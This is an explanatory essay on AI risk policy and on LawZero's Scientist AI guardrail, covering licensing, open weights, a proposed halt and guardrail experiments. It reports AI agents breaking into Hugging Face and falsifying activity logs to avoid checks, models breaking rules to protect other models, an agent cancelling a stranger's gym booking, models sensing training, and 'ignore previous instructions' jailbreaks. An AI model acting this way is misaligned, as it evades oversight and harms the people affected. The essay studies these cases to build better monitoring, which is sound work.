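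Other measures reduce one harm and add to another. A chatbot that could read a user's web searches might be better at telling a curious student from someone planning an attack, but every user would lose some privacy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give this example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In the FAQ, Bengio proposes making people register in person for internet accounts that let them act online. He expects this to protect democracy and reduce existential risk by making it harder for AI systems to pose as people. Registration would also make it harder for dissidents to stay anonymous.

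### Licences and the concentration of power

A licensing system would let a regulator decide who may build or release frontier models. If only ten approved companies could run a dangerous model, rather than ten thousand, fewer people could misuse it, and inspectors could watch those who still had access. In Bengio's formula, this lowers PB and PC. But the ten companies would face less competition, and everyone else, including governments, would depend on them.

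Bengio acknowledges in the essay that licences and limits on open-source distribution could harm democracy, because the people who control the few permitted laboratories "may wield dangerously excessive power". Under his broad definition of catastrophe, licences could therefore lower one catastrophic risk while raising another.

Bengio says in the FAQ that he would restrict access to a system only if it is superhuman and nobody has shown it to be safe, and that he wants most other uses of AI to continue or even speed up. He would have international organisations that serve no single company or country control the most powerful systems, and committees decide what to ask a new system to do first. He worries most about an improvement that suddenly makes one system far more capable than all others. Many safe but weaker systems might then offer little protection.

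It is difficult to decide what counts as safe. Bengio says that nobody yet knows how to build an AI system that is guaranteed to be safe. A strict regulator might therefore never approve wider access, while a lenient one might approve it based on tests that a capable system could cheat on.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise three practical objections to requiring licences. Malicious developers can ignore the requirement. Licensing could also leave many products relying on the same few models, so that one flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And only researchers at the licensed companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. The first objection is weaker as long as training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The other two would apply even if everyone obeyed the law.

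### Restrictions on open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They cannot recall it, and a user can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

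Open weights can help with some present harms. An equality group could test an open model for bias without asking the developer, and a small company could use one to avoid depending on a large supplier. But open weights make other present harms worse, because someone can remove the safeguards from an open image model and use it to make sexual deepfakes. A ban on open weights would therefore divide people who work on present harms.

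The issue became a political fight in the United States in July 2026. Masnick (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, amid alarm about Chinese ones. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, organised an open letter against such limits. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) cites a Microsoft count of more than 270 signatory organisations by 3 August. OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence became news. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, had not signed by the end of July, although it opposed a blanket ban. The lobbying continued into December, when the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to the models (Dille,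 *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

These positions are weak evidence about safety. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models, and companies that sell access to closed models would gain from a ban on free alternatives.

An American ban might also achieve little. Chinese laboratories are now the default source of open-weight models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). People outside the United States could keep downloading those models. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A delay of a few months is still useful if hospitals and power companies use it to fix their software, and Kapoor and Narayanan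 accept that some checks before release could give defenders time.

American law could limit such restrictions too. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends that any licensing system include the protections that speech receives.

### Agreement on a measure without agreement on the reason

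Stix and Maas propose an incompletely theorized agreement for problems that cannot wait, where the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what such agreements have made possible. Countries with very different philosophies could accept the same list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

For AI, they suggest policies on military uses, disinformation, surveillance and manipulation, and how researchers handle work that others could misuse. People could support a rule against AI disinformation for different reasons without settling which matters more. One supporter might worry about the next election, while another might think that a society unable to agree on basic facts would handle a catastrophe badly.

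Stix and Maas also describe how such agreements fail. Because the parties never examine their disagreement, they may not know at what point it will divide them. An early deal on one policy may end the discussion that would have led both to a better one. And the parties may settle on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which requires nobody to do anything. Stix and Maas therefore advise tying each agreement to a specific measure.

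Whistleblower protection suits this approach because it works the same way for any danger. Licensing suits it badly because someone who fears misuse wants few licences, while someone who fears corporate power wants either many or none. Both might vote for a law that creates a licensing authority and then fight over its decisions.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which took decades to change the economy and remained under human control. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They are more concerned about entrenched discrimination, job losses, concentrated power and a weakened press.

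They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Their proposals fall into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and expertise, for example through research on risks and technical staff in government
- preparing defences that help in any future, such as early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection
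- spreading AI and power over it more widely, through competition, open-weight models and several regulators instead of one

They think people with very different views of AI should be able to accept the first three groups, which include much of the shared oversight that Bengio wants. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they still cautiously recommend it and want governments to be ready to change course.

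Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience largely because a policy's assumptions may turn out to be wrong. A policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands fails if someone steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one, and a country that relied on it would have few other defences. Better hospitals and more secure software are useful even if AI never becomes very dangerous. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their later essay, they recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later governments removed most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

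The Hugging Face attack weakens one part of their argument. In 2025 they wrote that organisations would give AI systems important responsibilities only after the systems proved reliable in less critical work. OpenAI's agents broke into another company before reaching that stage, while OpenAI was still testing them. But the damage was limited, so the incident did not show that society could not recover from such failures.

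A bigger problem is that governments may not build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it requires legislatures, agencies, schools, hospitals and companies to act together, and that the US federal government has done little so far. Restrictions on a few AI companies are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone. Resilience is a sound policy for harms that society can survive, but it only protects people if someone funds it.

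### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, reject both licences and resilience as too weak. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's.

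Their argument starts from how developers make AI. Developers use an automated process to adjust billions of numbers whose meaning they mostly cannot read, rather than writing goals into the system, so they cannot check what goals result. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) adds that engineers normally learn from failures, but a system much smarter than people could hide its faults until nobody was able to stop it, so the first serious failure might also be the last.

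If this is right, shared oversight misses the main danger. Incident reports and liability help people learn from failures they survive, and an audit is useless if the system can deceive the auditor. Partial success may not help much either. Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay all of the deaths rather than prevent 5% of them. For the same reason, he sees little value in banning data centres in one state or country. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* likewise objects that a ban within the United States would leave Chinese companies free to build superintelligence.

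Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, describe what a worldwide halt would involve. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want the two countries to lead a treaty. Governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would let an international agency pause training that looked dangerous. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same site, accepts military force as a last resort against a country that refused to comply.

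The treaty would restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 calculations now would need 10^24 in just over two years and fit under the limit.

This erosion is central to the disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan, who say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues think chips are such a bottleneck, at least for now. Both sides expect that better methods will weaken control over chips. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restrictions would have to become increasingly intrusive, so governments should prepare for widespread access, whereas Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must act soon, before control becomes impossible. They doubt that resilience would be enough because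 some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and too difficult to defend against.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that a halt would delay useful technology, hurt the AI industry and create powers that a government could abuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI paper, lists among the halt's drawbacks that it is "not a complete strategy". Scher and colleagues reply to the concern about abuse that if a company managed to control a superintelligence, between one and ten people might hold unprecedented power. The book's website adds, in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, that the treaty would forbid governments to build superintelligence too.

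A halt would do little about existing discrimination. People could keep using current products such as ChatGPT, according to *Can a technology really be stopped?* on the same site, and the hiring tool would go on rejecting women. But a halt could slow job losses and prevent new forms of misuse, and Scher and colleagues point out that people who don't fear misalignment might support it for those reasons. Supporters would then have an incompletely theorized agreement, in which they back the most drastic measure without agreeing on why.

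A Lawfare review calls the book's central claim unproven. Scher and colleagues answer such doubts by saying that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That is a good argument for burdensome precautions, but to show that only a halt would suffice, they also need to show that researchers are unlikely to solve alignment while development continues. The agent incidents of 2026 support them in part, because OpenAI's training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal, but they provide much less evidence about whether people could correct a more capable system in time.

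### Choosing between measures on a fixed budget

People who accept the same facts may still want different measures, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government can afford only one of three measures. A shared measure, such as incident reporting, cuts present harm by 6 units and catastrophic harm by 3. A measure against present harm alone cuts it by 10, and one against catastrophe alone cuts catastrophic harm by 5. Let w be how much a unit of catastrophic harm counts compared with a unit of present harm.

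| Measure | Total benefit | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 6 + 3w | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Present harm only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Catastrophe only | 5w | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The shared measure beats the one for present harm when 6 + 3w is more than 10, so w must be above about 1.33. It beats the one for catastrophe when 6 + 3w is more than 5w, so w must be below 3. A person who thinks catastrophe is almost impossible will have a w near zero and prefer to spend everything on present harm. A person who expects extinction will have a w far above 3 and may also reject the joint programme, preferring the measure for catastrophe.

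Both sides should prefer the shared measure to dividing the money. If half the budget buys half the effect, an even split between the two specialised measures cuts present harm by 5 and catastrophic harm by 2.5. The shared measure cuts both by more, whatever the value of w. Each side should therefore hold out for its own measure only if it has a good chance of winning most of the budget.

Side effects change the result. If the measure against catastrophe were a licence that concentrated power and so added 2 units of present harm, its benefit would be 5w − 2, and the shared measure would remain the best choice up to w = 4. Yudkowsky's argument changes the result more. If only a halt can prevent extinction, the shared measure just delays the catastrophe a little, so the 3 units of catastrophic harm it seems to remove should count for almost nothing.

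The total budgets of bodies such as equality commissions and AI safety institutes are a poor measure of how much governments spend on each kind of harm. An equality commission also investigates employers who use no AI, and an AI safety institute may test whether the same model can help with fraud and with weapons.

### Whether to discount uncertain and distant risks

The sceptic in the FAQ argues that people should give much less weight to distant and uncertain risks, and basically ignore extinction. Bengio agrees that uncertainty should reduce a risk's weight, and says this is one reason he cares about present harms. But he thinks the size of the harm has to count too. In the budget example, w would depend on both likelihood and size, so a catastrophe ten times less likely could keep the same weight if it were ten times worse.

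Delay reduces the weight of a future harm less than the sceptic suggests. At an illustrative discount rate of 3% a year, a harm ten years away keeps about 74% of its weight, and one twenty years away keeps about 55%. In 2023, Bengio estimated that superhuman AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. A delay that short doesn't justify ignoring the risk, so anyone who wants to ignore it has to argue that it is very improbable.

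Bengio also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". If a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks the right response is to work out the details and learn how to deal with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole calculation. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen. Estimates differ enormously, and a person who assigns an almost infinite value to avoiding extinction can justify nearly any policy. This is a serious problem for Bengio's point about size because no one can say what w is.

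The objection applies less to Bengio's distinction between unlikely and uncertain risks, because the distinction requires no number. It supports research and monitoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund. It gives less support to licences or a halt, which would impose costs before anyone had worked out the details. Bengio argues against waiting because societies adapt slowly and governments take a long time to pass laws, so countermeasures that start only once the danger is clear may come too late.

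## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals that checks other systems

Defensive AI reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it is itself safe. A guardrail (a component that checks an AI system's proposed action or answer and can block it) has to be very capable to judge where a capable agent's plan would lead. It also needs access to the agent's plans and the power to stop them. If developers trained it the same way as the agent, it could have the same faults.

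Lu and Bengio describe a minor example of what a guardrail would have to catch. An Australian man asked an AI agent if it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man told it to undo this, but it could not restore the booking. A second model could have blocked the request if it had predicted the cancellation and reported it honestly, though one trained to please the same customer might have let it through.

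The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked out how to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, which could have made them harder to check. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio also cite research in which models broke safety rules to protect other models. A guardrail with that tendency might approve actions it was supposed to stop.

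LawZero, a Montreal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, wants to solve this problem by separating prediction from action. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate what is likely to happen, and separate code that people can inspect would decide what to do. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using Scientist AI to monitor the most capable AI systems and block their harmful actions.

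### Records of who said what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Scientist AI. The design starts with the training data, which would separate facts from claims to keep the system from imitating human drives such as self-preservation. This step is called contextualisation.

Direct measurements, the results of running computer code and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If a company announces that its product is safe, the record shows only that the company said so. The predictor still has to consider whether the product is safe, as one possible explanation for the announcement.

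Bengio and colleagues expect this to teach the predictor about the world rather than about what people tend to say, because one fact can explain many statements. For example, a drug that causes headaches would explain patients' complaints, doctors' notes and a warning on the packet. This is plausible, but they present it as an assumption that researchers still need to test. Outside science and mathematics, the data would contain few confirmed facts, so the predictor might learn to treat "true" as meaning "what reliable people say", which would be a poor guide to dangers that nobody has written about.

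Contextualisation might also make the system harder to trick. People sometimes get around a chatbot's safeguards by telling it to ignore its previous instructions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that the predictor would treat such a message as a record that someone wrote those words, and would not have been trained to obey them. LawZero adds that this needs more study.

### The Bayesian posterior

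The predictor estimates a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given the evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability before seeing the evidence, and adjusts it according to how well each possibility explains that evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of products of some kind are safe. Companies call 99% of their safe products safe, but also 90% of their unsafe ones. After a company says that its product is safe, the probability that it is safe becomes:

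(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.81

The announcement hardly changes the probability that the product is safe, because companies make similar announcements whether or not their products are safe. If the product then passes an independent test that 95% of safe products and only 10% of unsafe ones pass, the probability rises to 0.98.

Scientist AI would apply the same reasoning to a huge range of possible explanations of the world, giving simpler ones a higher prior probability. No computer could do this exactly, so a neural network would learn to approximate the result. For difficult questions, a second component, the Explainer, would suggest intermediate statements, like the steps of an argument. People could read these statements, and the predictor would estimate how likely each one was to be true.

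Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest, even if it is sometimes wrong, when its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of explanation it can consider, and not on the effects the answers might have.

### Consequence invariance

A predictor could learn to manipulate people if developers rewarded it for what happened after it answered. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and so come true. If developers then rewarded the predictor for being right, they would be rewarding it for causing the failure.

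The design therefore requires consequence invariance, meaning that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its score depends on how closely it approximates the posterior for those data. It can still learn to predict the effects of its own forecasts, such as how a warning would affect a bank. Developers can also record what happens after release and use it to train a later version, but they cannot use it to choose between versions. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break this rule, and commercial pressure could tempt companies to do so.

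Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They relabel future events without changing the past or any prior probability, for example by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives matching answers before and after the relabelling. The design requires the training process to have this symmetry, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make asymmetric errors.

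The definition of consequence invariance rules out some hidden goals but not all. In one example, forecasts push a point left or right along a line. A consequence-invariant predictor could steer the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image, but it could not steer it towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would steer it towards −5. The definition is also hard to check from a system's behaviour, and researchers have not yet worked out exactly how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding effects.

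A forecast can have more than one right answer when publishing it changes the outcome. If a bank is forecast to have a 5% risk of failure, depositors might stay calm and the risk might stay at 5%, while a forecast of 90% might cause a panic that raises the risk to 90%. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to the scaffold, the code around the predictor, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. These could include selecting the less harmful forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a paper on a related kind of prediction system, also places this problem in the scaffold rather than the predictor. Someone still has to decide which consequences are better, but others can read that decision in the code.

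### The guardrail rule

Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely a particular harm is if the system goes ahead, and how likely it is if the system abstains. The designers choose the harm in advance. The guardrail then compares the two probabilities as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The guardrail blocks the action if:

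log-odds of harm when acting − log-odds of harm when abstaining ≥ threshold

The table applies a threshold of 1 to three invented cases.

| Harm if the system abstains | Harm if it acts | Excess log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.31 | Blocked |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 | Allowed |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | Allowed |

In the first case, the log-odds rise from −6.91 to −4.60. A threshold of 1 blocks any action that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more.

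The third case shows a drawback of measuring relative changes. The action adds 20 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.9 points in the first case, but the guardrail allows it because the odds rise by a smaller factor. Designers could fix this by also limiting the absolute increase.

Small increases can also add up. Ten actions that each doubled the odds of harm would all pass, but together they would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 51%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the system's whole period of use. They suggest that each release could use up part of a fixed risk budget, but leave the details to later work.

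The rule also treats abstaining as the safe option, which suits a chatbot that can decline to answer but works less well in emergencies. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes installing a patch for a software flaw. The predictor would estimate how likely the patch was to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. If attackers were already using the flaw, doing nothing could be the most dangerous choice, so the designers would need a different default.

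Defining the harm is also difficult. According to Bengio and colleagues, a definition that a powerful system could not exploit would arguably solve alignment by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for a guardrail because it affects only what the guardrail blocks, not what training rewards. The predictor can also consider several interpretations of an ambiguous definition. But a guardrail that checked only for deaths would have let the gym agent cancel a stranger's booking.

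### The safety theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm too far above what they would be if the system never answered. At every stage of training:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar total error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If R stayed the same but C were a billion, the limit would be 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

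The proof itself is a few lines of algebra. The safety case depends on four assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of error.
- Training does not make them much more common within a level.
- Training does not reward predictions for their effects.
- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the system towards harm.

Bengio and colleagues support the first assumption by arguing that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve 10,000 messages for the chatbot to gradually harm 100 users over 100 risky messages each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. They add that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not require independence.

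However, real errors may be far from independent. A neural network applies the same learned patterns to many inputs, so a single mistake, such as treating affectionate messages as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. Predictors with that fault might be common. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, and that their estimate of rarity could fail if harmful errors barely affected the total error. They expect varied data, including many paraphrases and contradictions, to expose such faults.

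The second assumption has better support, because Scientist AI would not be rewarded for causing harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, for example if they shared some feature with accurate ones.

No one can calculate C or R directly, but researchers could test the first assumption by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar error. Finding many would show that the assumption was wrong, though finding none would not prove it right.

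A simpler result does not depend on the second assumption. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the exact posterior, so if a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe, the real system should become safe too. But this does not guarantee safety at earlier stages, and even the exact posterior could miss a danger if the data contained too little evidence of it.

### Harms outside the theorem

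The theorem does not cover honest mistakes. A predictor with little information about a new chemical might underestimate its danger without any hidden goal.

It does not cover human misuse either. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor might put the chance of success at 55% and the chance that its answer would lead to harm at 30%. The guardrail would then withhold the answer. But the predictor has no moral objection to answering, so anyone who could remove the guardrail would get the answer.

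The theorem also does not cover several predictors that interact, or agents built on top of the predictor. Such an agent could have goals and look for actions whose danger the predictor underestimated. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might contain knowledge that never appears in its readable explanations.

These gaps limit how much of Bengio's spectrum of harms the theorem covers. It applies best to harms that require sustained deception, such as an AI system's escape from human control. But the guardrail could approve a single biased hiring decision, or a single message that encourages self-harm, by mistake and without any deception. The guardrail could check for such harms, but the theorem gives no assurance that it would detect them.

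### An earlier limit on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious guardrail. It compares the guardrail to a committee of wise people with different theories about the world, one of whom is right. If their predictions were averaged, the others could outweigh the one member who correctly foresees a disaster, so it would be safer to listen to the most pessimistic member.

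The guardrail does this only for reasonably plausible theories. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The table shows four invented theories, with α set at 0.05.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | Yes |
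| B | 0.30 | 0.002 | Yes |
| C | 0.08 | 0.20 | Yes |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | No |

The probability-weighted average prediction is about 3.5%, but the highest among the theories kept is 20%. If the limit were 10%, a guardrail based on the average would allow the action, while the cautious guardrail, which uses the highest prediction, would block it.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays on the list throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is there, the real chance of harm cannot exceed the highest prediction from any theory on the list. This result holds even when circumstances change over time. They also prove a version for independent observations from one unchanging source. After enough such observations, the real chance of harm is no higher than the prediction of the theory with the largest product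 of posterior probability and predicted harm. But nobody knows in advance how many observations are enough.

This method depends on the true explanation being among the theories considered. If none of them accounts for the way an accident will happen, even the most pessimistic theory may predict that the action is safe. Bengio and colleagues address this in the later design by considering every explanation that people could write in words, mathematics or code, and giving each a prior probability.

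This makes the list more likely to include the true theory, but it can make the earlier limit useless. Suppose the true theory's prior is one in a million and the designers want 90% confidence (δ = 0.1). Then α must be below one in ten million. The list would include theory D and probably many stranger ones, and for almost any action, at least one theory would predict disaster.

Bengio and colleagues showed this problem in a small experiment. They simulated an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions and learned which gave the highest rewards. If a reward was too high, the machine exploded, ending the round. They ran 10,000 rounds of up to 25 choices with each guardrail. When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in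 between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction. The experiment found a clear trade-off between safety and usefulness, although LawZero maintains that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

The 2024 paper also raises the problem of faulty records. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records, so more data of the same kind cannot show which is right. If α is low enough, the cautious guardrail keeps both theories and could block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

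### What LawZero has built so far

The 2026 design is a plan and a mathematical argument, not a working system. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it. They also have not tested whether their training method would produce an accurate predictor. They propose experiments, such as checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers when someone rewords a question.

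In one of LawZero's published experiments on existing language models, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models, which had between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances during training, so models might be able to notice that they are in training. This result is a reason to worry about tests of ordinary models, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

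In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its final product would be. LawZero's immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models.

LawZero could build a Scientist AI faster by adapting an existing language model, but the safety argument depends on training the predictor from the start on contextualised data. An adapted model might already have learned to imitate human goals. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments with one could still provide evidence about the approach.

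### A test of guardrails made from ordinary language models

In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Their guardrails used ordinary language models, not Scientist AI. The agents performed simulated household tasks and digital office tasks. In the office tasks, they had to respect limits on tools and private information.

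Each agent worked without a predictor, with one it could consult, or with mandatory checks. A mandatory check could block an action and make the agent propose another. In the main comparison, the same model served as both agent and predictor. The table gives scores out of 100 for the digital tasks.

| Model | Safety without predictor | Safety with optional advice | Safety with mandatory checks | Completion without predictor | Completion with mandatory checks |
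|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Mandatory checks raised the safety score of all four models, although GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. Optional advice lowered the safety score of two models. Agents asked for advice in only 25% to 47% of the digital tasks, and when they did, they often changed their plans without making them safer. A guardrail therefore seems to need to be able to block actions.

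The household results were worse. Mandatory checks raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered it slightly for Qwen and GPT and by about seven percentage points for GLM. Checking also multiplied the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, by about 6.3 on digital tasks and 3.2 on household tasks. Scientist AI might also require a lot of computation, since its guardrail needs two estimates of harm for each decision and may average over several explanations.

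Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately by showing models the beginning of a recorded task and asking whether a particular later action would break a rule. The models looked up to six actions ahead on digital tasks and three on household tasks. Several models found a much smaller share of the risky actions after the first step, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Accuracy can be misleading because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 95% accurate even though it misses all 5.

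This test was in one respect harder than a guardrail's job, because the models had to predict the risk of one particular later action, while a guardrail has to predict only whether harm will follow at some point. Some models also did better than others at longer range. Even so, weak long-range prediction is a serious problem for a defence against catastrophe, because the most dangerous plans may consist of many steps that each look harmless.

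More accurate predictions may not be enough to stop an agent from breaking rules. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the actual result. With Qwen, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and the agent still broke rules later. When they reversed the predictions, so that safe actions looked risky and risky ones looked safe, the safety score rose to 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7. The agent probably broke fewer rules because it did so little, so a guardrail's safety score is hard to interpret without its completion score.

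These results do not show that Scientist AI would fail, because its training is meant to produce more honest and better calibrated predictions. But even an honest predictor could fail to identify how an action might lead to disaster. It might then put the risk at 1% whether the system acted or abstained, so the excess log-odds would be zero and the guardrail would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues expect uncertainty to make the guardrail more careful, but this works only if the predictor's possible explanations include one that connects the action to the harm. The more pessimistic rule from 2024 would give such explanations more influence, but would also block more harmless actions.

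## Defensive AI in computer security

Computer security is the largest real trial so far of AI as a defence against attackers who also use AI. The defenders use ordinary frontier models, rather than anything like Scientist AI, to protect software that billions of people depend on. The results matter at both ends of Bengio's spectrum, because criminals already break into the computers of schools and charities, and a large enough attack could cut off a region's power or water.

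The offence-defence balance is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. It affects PD, the term in Bengio's formula for the chance that existing defences protect people from catastrophe. A model that is good at finding software flaws could shift the balance either way, because defenders can repair the flaws it finds and attackers can use them to break in.

### The race to repair a flaw

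A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the program's owner did not intend, such as read private files. To remove one, someone has to find it, check that it is real and report it to the program's maintainers. They write, test and release a repair, called a patch. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the patch.

People who find a software vulnerability usually keep the details secret at first. According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), the industry's convention is to publish them 90 days after discovery or, if a patch is ready before then, about 45 days after the patch. Publication warns users, but it also helps attackers find the flaw. Attackers can also find it by studying what the patch changed.

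| Step | What AI speeds up | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Reading large programs and testing where they might fail | Very little |
| Checking and reporting it | Reproducing the fault and drafting a report | Experts who discard errors and duplicates |
| Writing and releasing a patch | Proposing a repair | Maintainers who decide whether the repair is safe |
| Installing the patch | Some of the testing | Each organisation that has to schedule the update, sometimes by interrupting a service |

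A finished patch, unlike a vaccine, costs almost nothing to copy. But defenders have to complete every step for every serious flaw, because a single open flaw is enough for an attacker.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the defender repairs 90 of the flaws, that chance falls to 40%. If the attacker then gets a better model that raises the chance of finding each remaining flaw to 20%, the chance of finding at least one rises to 89%. A defender therefore gains most by getting the better model first and using the head start to repair nearly all the flaws.

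### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

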